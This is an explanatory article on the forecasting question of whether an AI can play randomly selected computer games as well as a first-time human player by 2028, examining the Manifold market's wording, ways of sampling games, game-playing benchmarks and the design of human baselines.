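# Can AI play randomly selected computer games at human level without practice? How forecasters judge the question

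## The question, its wording and where it came from

In February 2023 the American blogger Scott Alexander estimated the probability that, by 2028, an AI could play a computer game without practice about as well as a person trying it for the first time. Forecasters have since debated the question and bet on it.

Suppose a person and an AI are each given a strategy game that neither has seen before. After the tutorial, the person builds too many barracks and too few farms, and loses the first game to the easiest computer opponent. In the second game they build farms first, and by the fifth they usually win. The AI has to do about as well as the person in its first game, which can mean losing, and then improve at roughly the same pace.

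AI's famous victories over human players came through practice. Developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts itself to earn more reward next time. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes programs that play one game in simulation over and over, sometimes millions of times, before they become proficient. In self-play, a common variety, the program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Self-play took a system for the battle game Dota 2 from barely matching one high-ranked player to beating top professionals within a month, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). But Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argue that even small changes to a game's design can break a previously superhuman program.

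Today the AI player would more likely be a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, including commands such as a click or a key press. The model needs a harness to carry out those commands. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external system around a model that determines, among other things, what input the model receives, which tools it can call and where its records are kept. *VISTA* (2026) describes a fairly simple harness for puzzle games. Each turn, the harness gives the model the current picture and a list of available actions. The model can look back at earlier frames, read exact pixel values or consult two files of its own notes. It then chooses one action, which the harness carries out.

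The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it plays. If it plays the tenth game better than the first, the reason is in-context learning, meaning that it uses the notes and the record of the first nine games included in its input.

### The two predictions

In 2018, Alexander published a list of five-year predictions, including a 70% chance that an AI would beat a top human player at StarCraft. He graded that list on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023), counted the StarCraft prediction as true, and wrote a new list for 2028. He put the new list's two items about computer games in general under a heading about language models that could answer email or order Chinese food, which suggests he had all-purpose assistants in mind more than specialist game programs.

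In the self-play prediction, an off-the-shelf AI receives a random computer game and an API, an interface that lets software operate the game. The AI may play against itself any number of times. Programmers may spend a few days making the AI compatible with the game, but they may not redesign the AI. Alexander gave a 25% chance that such an AI would reach "the performance of a mediocre human".

The no-practice prediction removes the unlimited self-play. The AI has to rely on what it has learned from other games or other kinds of data, play about as well as a first-time human player, and improve at about the same rate. Alexander would accept improvement ten times slower than a human's, "just not millions of times slower". He gave this prediction a 10% chance of coming true.

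He explained neither number, but together they imply a third. Write S for success with self-play and N for success without practice. The probability of N given S is

P(N | S) = P(N and S) / P(S).

If every AI that can play the games without practice can also play them with practice, then "N and S" is the same event as N, and the result is 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%. So Alexander thought there was a 60% chance that an AI able to master arbitrary games through endless practice would still need the practice.

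The "if" almost certainly holds. But mediocre players are harder to match than first-time players, so an AI might match beginners in its first hour and never reach a mediocre level, however long it trained. If two of Alexander's ten percentage points belonged to such cases, the conditional probability would fall to 0.08 / 0.25 = 32%. The conditional probability is therefore at most 40%.

### The market's criteria

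Alexander also posted the questions on Manifold, a prediction market where people buy shares in YES or NO and the price of a YES share serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. They trade in mana, a play money that Manifold's rules don't allow anyone to turn into cash. In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Alexander's markets, showed the self-play market at 65% and the no-practice market at 43%.

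The market about playing without practice is Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games…*. Its resolution criteria (the rules for settling it as YES or NO) differ from the blog post in a few places.

| | Self-play prediction | No-practice prediction | No-practice market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | A random game | A random game | A wide variety, with three genres as examples |
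| Practice | Unlimited play against itself | None | None |
| Human yardstick | A mediocre player | A first-time player | An amateur without practice |
| Rate of improvement | No condition | About the human rate; ten times slower is fine | About the human rate; ten times slower is fine |
| Time to connect the AI | A few days | A few days | Days, not months |
| Room for failure | None stated | None stated | Just under half |

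The question requires an AI that can "succeed at a wide variety of computer games", and Alexander's examples are shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. The wording refers to one AI, so three specialist programs, one for each genre, would not count. A system that handled only slow, turn-based games would miss two of the three examples.

Programmers get "days, not months" to connect the AI to a game. That is enough time to write a harness, but it rules out a project like a research team spending a year building a program for StarCraft.

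The AI is not allowed to practise. The market's wording omits the blog post's remark about knowledge from other games, but it does not forbid such knowledge, and the human also has plenty of it.

The AI must play at least as well as an amateur who has not practised either, and Alexander adds in brackets that "this might be very badly". For example, most people crash the first time they use a serious flight simulator, so an AI that crashed in the same way would meet the standard.

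The clause on improvement is therefore important, because without it a system that played hopelessly forever would pass in every game that is hard for beginners. Alexander allows the AI one "OOM" (order of magnitude), or ten times as long as a human newcomer, so if the newcomer wins a first match after two hours, the AI has about twenty. This allowance is generous. Popular Science reports that a reinforcement learning program driven by curiosity may need four million keyboard inputs, or some 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even wholly new mechanics in under ten hours. The comparison is rough, because finishing a game is different from grasping its mechanics, but for a person who takes nearly ten hours the gap is about fourfold. That is well within Alexander's allowance, provided that the 37 hours count as playing and not as practising.

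Finally, the AI has to manage all this "over 50% of the time", so it can fail to learn a few games. The blog post has no such threshold. Togelius and his colleagues propose a much stricter standard, without the factor of ten or any allowance for failures. The AI should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, or on Apple's App Store, after no more playing time than a human would need.

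### What the wording leaves open

Traders have found many gaps in the question's wording. One Manifold trader observed that "amateur human" could describe a random seven-year-old or an adult with thousands of hours in similar games. Another guessed that Alexander had meant "novice". The blog post supports that guess, since it uses a first-time player as the standard, but this specifies only the person's experience with the game being tested. Someone who has played twenty other shooters is still a first-time player of a new one, and will do far better in the first ten minutes than someone who has never aimed with a mouse.

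Alexander also did not specify whether the game keeps running while the AI decides what to do. Traders asked about this repeatedly, and one on Manifold addressed the question to him by name, assuming that multiplayer games would force the AI to play in real time. That is a reasonable assumption, since a match against other people cannot stop while one player thinks, and a shooter that paused before every shot would hardly be the same game. But the criteria do not ban pausing, and whether it is allowed could decide the outcome. In early 2026, one trader thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus models could arguably already play random games as well as amateurs if reaction time did not count.

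The criteria do not specify how to measure time when judging the rate of improvement. A trader on Manifold brought up AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which caught up with the chess engine Stockfish in four hours but, by the trader's reckoning, played tens or hundreds of thousands of games in that time. Similarly, sixty copies of an AI could play the unfamiliar strategy game for an hour and pool what they learn, until together they are as good as the newcomer is after an hour. The AI would then have learned at the human rate in elapsed time, but it would have needed sixty hours of total playing time across all copies, which fails by a wide margin even with the allowance of a factor of ten.

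Game time seems the right measure for two reasons. Alexander wrote a separate prediction for unlimited self-play, and the two predictions would be nearly the same if an AI could play thousands of matches during the newcomer's first hour. His phrase "millions of times slower" also fits game time better, because AlphaZero learned chess much faster than any human by the wall clock. One Manifold trader, who held YES shares and admitted that the conclusion hurt, also read the question as one agent against one human, with no speeding up and no parallel copies.

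"Over 50% of the time" could refer to games or to sessions. With ten games, an AI that always matches the newcomer in six and never in the other four passes either way. An AI that matches the newcomer in 90% of sessions in five games and 40% of sessions in the other five succeeds in 65% of all sessions, but it does so reliably in only five games, which is not over half. It is also unclear which games make up the total. One trader wondered whether half of the games on Steam would be enough, since many of them, in this trader's opinion, are visual novels with almost no gameplay.

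Alexander limits the time for building the harness but does not say what it may contain. Traders asked whether it could give the AI a list of enemy coordinates instead of the screen image, or even include an aimbot, a cheating tool that aims automatically. One objected to any connection to the game engine's internals. Alexander also does not say whether the AI may be bad in a different way from a human, for example by managing its economy well but making basic errors in moving its army. Nor does he say whether an unreleased system counts, though for his market on AI films, Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full…*, confirmation that the system exists is enough.

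"In 2028" could mean by 1 January 2028 or at any time before the year ends, which is thirteen or nearly twenty-five months from early December 2026. The evidence favours 1 January. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that all predictions without another date "are about 1/1/2028", and both game predictions lack one. The film question comes from the same list, and its title says "early 2028", which the forecasting company FutureSearch took to mean 1 January. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Alexander paraphrased the film question with the words "by 2028". The only evidence for the later date is the literal sense of the game market's title and the fact that he wrote "early" in the film market's title but not in this one. A trader asked him to change the title or extend the closing time, since an AI that appeared in December 2028 would make the title true while the market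 resolved NO.

### Who settles it

Alexander appears to have answered none of the traders' questions. The market's description had the same wording in April 2026 as in January 2025, and there is no reply from him under the questions.

His silence matters because the person who creates a Manifold market also resolves it. Manifold advises creators to set clear criteria and give a resolution date. Under its guidelines, moderators can correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong. If there is room for interpretation and the creator's choice is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but not change it. Alexander's reading will therefore probably stand on nearly every point above. A trader in Manifold's film market remarked that part of the bet was predicting how he would resolve it.

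Tighter rules would make the question easier to judge, but they could also change what it tests. Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game…*, came from a remark by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra about in-context learning. It gave the AI one hour to reach human level in a new type of game. That is easier to check, but it drops the comparison of learning rates that makes Alexander's version interesting. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* noted the general problem that the more detail a question writer adds, the more likely the rules are to diverge from the headline question.

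Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (24 February 2023), a reply to Alexander, gives the no-practice prediction a 30% chance of being true, 25% of being false and 45% of being "too hard to resolve".

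## Drawing games at random

The market asks about "randomly selected" computer games, but Alexander never said which list to select them from. The list could be every title on Steam, only the games in the top charts, or a set of small games that run in a web browser. A random draw also needs a rule for how likely each game is to come up. The rule could weight games by the hours people spend on them, so that a game with a million hours of play is a thousand times as likely to come up as one with a thousand. The same AI could pass under one list or rule and fail under another.

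### What a draw from Steam contains

Even the size of Steam's catalogue is uncertain. Indie-Games.eu's *Steam Released Nearly 9,000 New Games in Just Five Months of 2026* (2026) puts it at over 131,000 games in mid-May. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), a study of Steam reviews published in August, gives 158,899. Steam added only about 7,000 games between mid-May and 20 August, by the count in Notebookcheck's *Steam averages almost 70 new games a day in 2026* (2026), so the two totals probably differ in what they count as a game.

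Most games on Steam are obscure. PC Gamer's *More than 19,000 games launched on Steam this year* (2025) reported that 9,327 of that year's 19,112 releases had fewer than ten user reviews. How To Market A Game (2026), a blog for developers, found that 608 of 20,282 releases from 2025, or 3%, had reached 1,000 reviews. If someone drew twenty games at random from that year, about ten would have fewer than ten reviews, and there would be a 54% chance (0.97^20) that none had reached 1,000.

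Obscure games may be easier or harder for an AI than well-known ones. How To Market A Game estimates that about 75% of each year's releases come from first-time developers, hobbyists and makers of "shovelware", games made with little effort. Many of these are probably short and simple, which should help. But they may have bugs and poor tutorials, which may hurt an AI more than a person who has played other games and can often guess what the developer meant.

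Popular games are hard in more obvious ways. The same blog describes how first-person simulators have largely replaced management games among Steam's successful releases. Getting the toilets cleaned takes one click in a management game, but in a simulator an AI would have to move and aim in three dimensions to clean them itself.

The mix of genres changes too. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, action games make up 31.7% of the catalogue, adventure games 13.4%, casual games 12.7% and indie games 8.9%. The study probably gave each game a single label, since far more than 8.9% of Steam's games come from independent developers. Among games that had grossed over $1 million, action games account for 58% of all-time revenue, according to GameDiscoverCo, a newsletter about the games market.

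Suppose an AI matches a first-time player in 80% of other games but only 20% of action games. In a draw from the whole catalogue, it succeeds in

0.683 × 80% + 0.317 × 20% = 61%

of games, and passes. If each game's chance of selection depends on its revenue, the result is

0.42 × 80% + 0.58 × 20% = 45%,

and it fails. The two sources sort games into genres differently, so the exact figures mean little, but an AI that struggles with fast games could easily land on either side of the line.

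Weighting by hours played would favour games that people play for years. Counter-Strike 2 and Dota 2, both real-time games against human opponents, are usually near the top of Steam's most-played list. Beginners play them badly, as they do flight simulators, so the standard for the AI's first match would be low.

Browser games are at the other extreme. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 such games, includes the number puzzle 2048, a maze, and a runner in which the player only times jumps. Its five genres are arcade, platformer, puzzle, runner and simulation. It has no category for shooters or strategy games, which are two of Alexander's three examples.

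The list also needs a date, because the mix of popular genres can change within two years. In early 2024, puzzle games were the second most common genre among new Steam games with over 1,000 reviews, according to How To Market A Game, because one company had released many free hidden-object games with titles such as *100 Dino Cats*. By early 2026 this tactic had stopped working, and the genre had fallen in the ranking.

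Alexander's examples suggest he had recognisable commercial genres in mind, and a plain random draw may miss them. If one Steam game in 200 were a flight simulator, a draw of twenty would include one only about 10% of the time. A fairer way to interpret "a wide variety" would be to sort games with at least 1,000 reviews by genre and draw a fixed number at random from each.

### The visual novel objection

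The Manifold trader who asked whether half of Steam's games would be enough also guessed that visual novels make up about half of the catalogue. SteamDB, which tracks Steam, describes visual novels as interactive, story-driven games. The player mostly reads and sometimes chooses what a character says or does.

Half is probably too high an estimate for visual novels' share of Steam. Steam treats them as a subdivision of its main genres, so the genre figures limit their share but do not give it. If action games are 31.7% of the catalogue and hardly any of them are visual novels, then visual novels would have to be 73% of everything else to reach half of Steam, which would leave 18% of the catalogue for every puzzle, strategy, racing, sports and role-playing game.

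Even a much smaller share would matter, because a vision-language model can read the text and click its way to an ending about as well as a newcomer can. Call the share of such easy passes v. To reach half overall, the AI then has to succeed in only

(0.5 − v) / (1 − v)

of the other games. That is 44% if a tenth of the games are easy passes and 37.5% if a fifth are. If the trader were right about half, a single success in a real game would be enough.

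Excluding every game tagged as a visual novel would be crude. Players influence the tags, and developers do not always classify their own games accurately, as WN Hub's *Benchmark of Steam Genres* (2026) warns. A better test would be whether a person can do badly at the game. If ten first-time players all reach the end and their results do not differ, the game cannot show whether an AI plays as well as they do. The testers should set this rule before the draw, since afterwards they could find a reason to drop a game that the AI had failed.

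### Earlier ways of choosing unseen games

Researchers have been dealing with the same problem since at least 2005, when the first General Game Playing competition took place. Competing programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal notation, the Game Description Language, and have to play from those rules alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that such programs can interpret any game that the language can express. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that the solver keeps its reasoning machinery when the game changes. The language defines an exact but narrow population of games. Its original version covered only games without chance or hidden information, and the program never had to read a screen or work out the rules for itself.

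The Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play games for the Atari 2600 console, came closer to a random draw. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and his colleagues started from a Wikipedia list of 381 Atari games. They kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, had a single-player mode and ran in their emulator, leaving out prototypes and adult games. They drew 50 of these at random as test games and tuned their methods on five others.

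A draw like this can be used only once, because afterwards every developer knows which games are in the test. Togelius made that complaint about Atari benchmarks in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016). The supply of Atari games is finite and new ones are difficult to make, so developers can adjust a whole system to the games they know it will face. He and his colleagues built the General Video Game AI competition so that the AI's designer could not know the games beforehand.

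Its games also use a description language, which makes new ones fairly easy to write. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) counts over 100 simple arcade-style games, each with five levels that have the same rules but different numbers and positions of objects. In the main planning track, programs can simulate the results of their moves before choosing. The later learning track is closer to Alexander's question. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) describes it as requiring a program to learn a new game quickly without any earlier training on it.

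Still, small arcade games that researchers write for a competition are a poor stand-in for the games people buy.

### AI GameStore

In *AI GAMESTORE* (February 2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues tried to sample from the games that people choose to play. They call their ideal population the "Multiverse of Human Games". It covers every game that people could design for each other and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. Nobody can sample from that population, so they used store charts.

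They took Apple's top 100 games in five categories (action, adventure, casual, puzzle and board) in each of fifteen countries. That makes 7,500 chart places but presumably fewer games, since a game can chart in many countries. They added the top 500 indie games on Steam, then kept only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored these games for suitability. A suitable game was playable within a few minutes, could run as JavaScript, had a measurable score, and did not depend on specialised knowledge, as poker does. This left 100 games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each from a description, with keyboard controls, a pause function and levels that got harder. After automatic tests for bugs, a researcher played the game and told a language model what to fix, usually over about five rounds. Each game took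 around half an hour to make.

Three of the researchers then rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities. The last two columns of the table cover games in which one ability clearly dominates. The final column gives the models' score as a percentage of the median human score.

| Ability | What the player has to do | Average demand | Games it dominates | Models' score |
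|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Match or count objects by shape, colour or size | 2.23 | 17 | 15.5% |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | Make precise, well-timed movements | 2.04 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Physical reasoning | Predict paths and impacts | 0.96 | 6 | 6.9% |
| Planning | Think many steps ahead | 0.95 | 4 | 3.6% |
| World-model learning | Discover rules that the description omits | 0.52 | 3 | 4.2% |
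| Social reasoning | Work out what other characters intend | 0.50 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Memory | Use information from earlier in the game | 0.20 | 0 | – |

The games depend heavily on visual processing and timing, and much less on planning and memory. Models scored over four times as high in games dominated by visual processing as in those dominated by planning. That ratio is uncertain because there were only four planning games, but a sample with more strategy games would probably have produced lower scores.

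The team tested seven vision-language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-32B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played each game three times, for two minutes of game time, and the game paused every second so the model could decide what to do. The researchers compared the results with those of 106 people who also played each game for two minutes.

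The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. To combine the games, Ying and colleagues calculated a human-normalised score for each,

100 × (model's score / median human score),

limited it to between 1 and 10,000, and took the geometric mean. GPT-5.2 came first with 8.3 and Qwen-3-VL-32B last with 4.7, and the differences among the top six were within the margin of error.

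The number of games the AI plays at human level matters most for the market, but a geometric mean can hide it. A model that equalled the median human in half of the games and scored 1 in the rest would have a geometric mean of only 10. These models beat the median human in only a handful of easy casual games. They made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and typically reached 10–30% of the human level in the others. GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour coloured liquid into tubes where the rules didn't allow it, and in a remake of *Angry Birds* it often fired horizontally or away from the targets.

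Those scores are now out of date. Ying and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, on their ten public games. It scored 12.5, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. By October 2026, *VISTA* with GPT-5.6 Sol had passed the human median of 100 on the same ten games. Here the geometric mean could instead overstate how often an AI matches people. An AI that scored 1,000 in four games and 50 in the other six would have a geometric mean of about 166, even though it reached the human median in only four.

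AI GameStore also has weaknesses as a test of Alexander's question. Two minutes is too short to compare rates of improvement, and many strategy games have barely begun by then. The filters removed long games and games that are hard to score, so the selection was not random. The team compared its games with about 345,000 titles from Steam and another games database, and found that narrative games, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes were under-represented.

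To test how closely the remakes resemble the originals, Ying and colleagues had 25 people play the ten public games and then watch clips of the original and of an unrelated game. Participants rated the similarity of the mechanics at 85.6 out of 100 for the original and 16.8 for the unrelated game. This shows that the remakes are recognisable, but an unrelated game is a weak comparison. A two-minute keyboard version can preserve a commercial game's central mechanic but lose most of what makes the full game difficult, including its length and menus.

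### How many games are enough

Suppose the testers agree on a population, draw twenty games, and find that the AI matches first-time players in thirteen. That is 65%, which looks like a pass. But another twenty games might have gone differently, and a confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, runs between the two values of

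(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of games, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With thirteen successes in twenty games, it runs from about 43% to 82%, so an AI that fails in most of the population could plausibly have produced this result. With 65 successes in 100 games, the interval is about 55% to 74%, and all of it lies above half.

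The interval is entirely above 50% only if the observed share exceeds half by more than 0.98/√n. That requires at least fifteen successes in twenty games, or sixty in a hundred. An AI with a true success rate of 65% would reach fifteen out of twenty only about a quarter of the time. If the AI succeeds in 55% of the games tested, it takes about 385 games to show that its true success rate is above half.

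Alexander could accept less than 95% confidence, though. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, thirteen successes out of twenty would make it about 90% likely that the true rate is above half, which many people would consider enough to settle a bet.

The calculation assumes that each game is drawn at random from the population, and testing more games does not correct a biased selection. A thousand browser games, for example, would give a very precise estimate for browser games only. The calculation also assumes a clear result for each game, which would take several sessions to get in games where luck plays a large part.

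Testing a large sample of full-length games also takes a long time. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of the paper by Togelius and his colleagues, suggests that a skilled person may need tens of hours to learn a new game. At twenty hours each, a hundred games would take one human tester 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. An AI that used all of Alexander's tenfold allowance would play for 20,000 hours, although copies could play different games at the same time. Anyone who runs such a test for the market will probably use far fewer games or much shorter sessions.

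## Comparing an AI with a first-time human player

Suppose the randomly selected game is a racing game and the AI drives its first lap in 95 seconds. Whether that is human level depends on whom we compare it with, how much that person has practised and which of their laps counts. Researchers have made these choices very differently, using "human level" to mean both a stranger's score in the first two minutes and a professional's average after two hours of practice.

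### Turning game scores into percentages

Seconds per lap and points in a puzzle game have no common unit, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores, on which a stated human reference equals 100. The usual formula in Atari research also needs a program that presses buttons at random:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

If random play earns 200 points, the human 300 and the AI 250, the AI scores 50 because it is halfway from random play to the human. Ying and colleagues used a simpler formula for AI GameStore that leaves out random play. It gives the same AI 83 if the median person also earns 300. This formula removes the need to test a random player, but it overstates an AI's skill in games that award points for almost anything.

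The simpler formula also fails when lower numbers are better. If a person drives the lap in 80 seconds and the AI takes 95, the AI scores 119 despite being slower. If a random driver needs 200 seconds, the Atari formula gives a more sensible 88. Ying and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring every game's score to rise as the player makes progress.

The Atari formula gives better players lower scores when the human does worse than random play, which could happen in games that newcomers play very badly. In a hypothetical flight simulator, a random player stays in the air for 200 seconds, while a newcomer who pulls too hard on the stick lasts 150. An AI that lasts 180 seconds beats the newcomer but scores only 40, while one that crashes after 100 seconds scores 200.

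The market doesn't need either formula. It is enough to know whether the AI's result in each game is at least as good as the human's. Percentages are useful for describing the size of a gap or combining many games into one number.

### Four human baselines

In 2015, DeepMind compared a learning program with a professional games tester on 49 Atari games. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) quotes the procedure. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, and DeepMind used the average score as the human reference. The tester could not pause, save or reload. DeepMind turned the sound off so the human and the program received the same information. It counted the program as comparable to the tester if it scored above 75% of the tester's score.

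Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, was unsure how good such testers are. She found higher scores online for a few of the games, though the time limit may explain part of the difference. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual Atari set, so it beat a competent player but probably not the best ones. This baseline is too demanding for Alexander's question, because his amateur has not had two hours of practice.

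AI GameStore's human players were much closer to beginners. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, with an average age of 39, through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid study participants. Each person played ten randomly assigned games, so each game had about eleven players. They could restart a game within its two-minute limit but never returned to it afterwards. The human reference is the median, or middle, score.

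This median may be slightly higher than a true beginner's. The remakes are based on some of the most popular games in the app stores, so some participants had probably played the originals. By their tenth game, they had also spent eighteen minutes using the same keyboard interface.

*GameWorld* bases its human comparison on two computer science postgraduates. The "novice" had never seen the games or tasks, while the "expert" had studied the rules and practised the controls. Both attempted all 170 tasks under the same limit as the AI agents, 100 clicks or key presses per task. The novice completed 55.3% of the tasks and the expert 77.1%. Practice probably explains most of that gap, but with only one person in each role, it could also reflect talent.

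*GameWorld*'s action budget may have put the human players at a disadvantage. A model's action usually lasts between a fifth and half a second, so a hundred actions amount to only 20 to 50 seconds of play. People do not normally limit their key presses, and the novice may have failed some tasks by running out of actions.

Whether some AIs count as "human-level" depends on which of these two students they are compared with. *VISTA* with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 63.3% over three runs, eight points above the novice and fourteen below the expert.

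ByteDance compared Game-TARS, its generalist game agent, with at least four people who had never played the four browser games in the test, and reported the best human score in each game. On average, the best of four random newcomers plays better than 80% of all newcomers, so this is a harder standard than AI GameStore's median.

The developers also ran the AI at least five times per game and kept its best result. This favours an erratic player, because an AI that reaches a given score in only 20% of its runs has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of reaching it at least once in five runs.

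| Baseline | People | Earlier practice | Play that counts | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2015 | One professional tester | About two hours per game | About 20 episodes of up to five minutes | Average score |
| AI GameStore | 106, about eleven per game | None with the remake | One two-minute session | Median score |
| *GameWorld* | Two postgraduate students | None for the novice; rules and controls for the expert | 100 actions per task | Each student's success rate |
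| Game-TARS | At least four | None | 20 seconds in two of the four games | Best score |

AI GameStore comes closest to the market's standard of an amateur without practice, because it uses a typical result from ordinary adults in their first session. *GameWorld*'s novice is also new to the games, but one computer scientist's results are weak evidence of how other people would play. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also uses first-time players, ten per game, but it compares humans and AI by the number of actions they take, and its games are unlike most commercial ones.

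None of the four baselines shows how fast newcomers improve. Measuring that would require recording the same people's results over hours of play.

### What a better baseline needs

Small details of a test can decide whether the AI or the human scores higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about pictures. In the hardest condition, people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and they answered 67% correctly. They answered 81% correctly when they read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked. On one group of questions, the gap between the easiest and hardest conditions was 24 points.

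Of the 20 AI models that took the test, 13 beat the people who had only glimpsed the pictures, but only six beat those who had read the question first and taken their time. Designers of a games test face similar choices, such as whether newcomers may read the list of controls before the clock starts. If the AI receives that list in its prompt and the humans have to discover the controls themselves, the AI has an advantage.

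Researchers seldom report such details. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. They recommend using the same questions, answer options and scoring for people and models. They also recommend publishing the time allowed, the display used, the number of people who answered each question and how much those people agreed with each other.

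The comparison also depends on which people play. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That would largely settle who counts as an "amateur human", a question Manifold traders had asked. The sample would exclude seven-year-olds, for example. It could include adults who have spent thousands of hours on similar games, as long as the game itself is new to them, but only in proportion to their share of the population.

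Burnell and colleagues also want people and AI systems to have the same instructions and access to tools. This is difficult in games, where a newcomer would need a notepad and a searchable recording of their own play to be as well equipped as the model in *VISTA*. Yet they think testers should judge an AI together with its built-in tools, though they acknowledge that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Alexander's rules allow a harness, so his AI may keep its tools, and the newcomer should at least be allowed to take notes.

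Human players who are a little bored, and who earn the same whatever they score, may not try very hard, and their median score will then be too easy for an AI to beat. AI GameStore's participants rated its games at 52 out of 100 for fun. A bonus for high scores would help motivate players. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, developers should describe how they recruited the human participants, how much time they allowed and what incentives they offered for doing well.

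The number of people needed depends on how close the result is. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of people that an AI outperforms. If it beats six out of ten newcomers in a game, the 95% Wilson interval for the true percentage runs from 31% to 83%. If it beats 60 out of 100, the interval is 50% to 69%. But testing a hundred newcomers in each of twenty games, at twenty hours per person, would take 40,000 hours, which is a lot of work for a play-money bet. Ten people per game will often be enough, because there is little doubt about the result when an AI scores a tenth of the human median or five times the median.

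### How good is "at least as well"?

One Manifold trader imagined two computers side by side, one controlled by the AI and the other by "some random human". The AI would have to beat the human in more than half of the games.

Under this rule, an AI that had achieved what Alexander described would probably fail the test. If it were exactly as good as a newcomer in every game, it would have a 50% chance of winning each contest, but only a 38% chance of winning six or more out of ten.

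The difficulty remains if the AI is compared with the median of many newcomers instead, because half of them also score below it. An AI whose usual score beat 45% of newcomers in every game would fail every game, although nobody watching could tell it from an ordinary beginner.

A fairer rule would count a game as matched when the AI's usual result beats, say, at least a quarter of newcomers. Alexander's wording allows this, since he compares the AI with "an amateur human", and that includes someone at the 30th percentile. It also allows the stricter rule, which sets the bar at the median. An AI that usually scores between the 25th and 50th percentiles would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the testers should choose a rule before they see any results.

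### Why averages mislead

Suppose an agent plays ten games and scores 1,000 in two of them and 60 in the other eight, with the human reference at 100. The arithmetic mean is

(2 × 1,000 + 8 × 60) / 10 = 248,

which looks far superhuman. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, reduces the influence of the two huge scores:

(1,000² × 60⁸)^(1/10) ≈ 105.

That still looks slightly better than human, but the agent reaches human level in only two of ten games, so it fails the market's rule by a wide margin.

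The median normalised score is a better guide, because it can exceed 100 only if the agent beats the human reference in at least half of the games. In this example it is 60. The choice of average can also change which model ranks higher. Ying and colleagues report a higher median for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Gemini 2.5 Flash (8.6 against 7.3) but a lower geometric mean (5.9 against 6.3). These differences are too small to mean much, and no model in that comparison had a median above 12.4.

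Averaging several attempts at the same game causes a similar problem. Under AI GameStore's rules, testers average a model's raw scores over its runs before comparing the result with the human median. If that median is 100 and the AI scores 10, 10 and 400, its average of 140 counts as better than human, even though it did badly in two of three sessions. *VISTA*'s total on the ten public games was 120 in one run and 149 in another, so luck plays some part. A safer method for the market would be to take the AI's median session in each game and count the games in which it matches the newcomers.

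### Failing differently from a person

The criteria don't forbid an AI from being "differently bad from a human", as one Manifold trader put it. Alexander compares how well the AI and the amateur play, so an AI that loses by the same margin as a person is equally good, even if it loses for strange reasons.

How well a player does can depend on what the testers measure. Suppose a newcomer in the racing game drives fast but hits the wall twice a lap, while the AI drives slowly and never crashes. The newcomer does better on lap time but worse on safety. The fairest measure is the game's own goal, which in a race is to finish first. Strategy games have a winner, and most shooters keep score. Performance is harder to measure in open-ended games, where players set their own goals, so testers would have to agree on a goal before anyone plays.

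There is good evidence that AI models and people fail at different things. In the picture test by Kang and colleagues, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even though those people had read the question first and had no time limit. People mostly failed on questions about small details in large images. The models' mistakes were spread over many kinds of questions, and hardly any question that people found easy was missed by nearly all of the stronger models. Two AIs may therefore fail in different games, but the market requires a single AI, so one model's successes cannot make up for another's failures.

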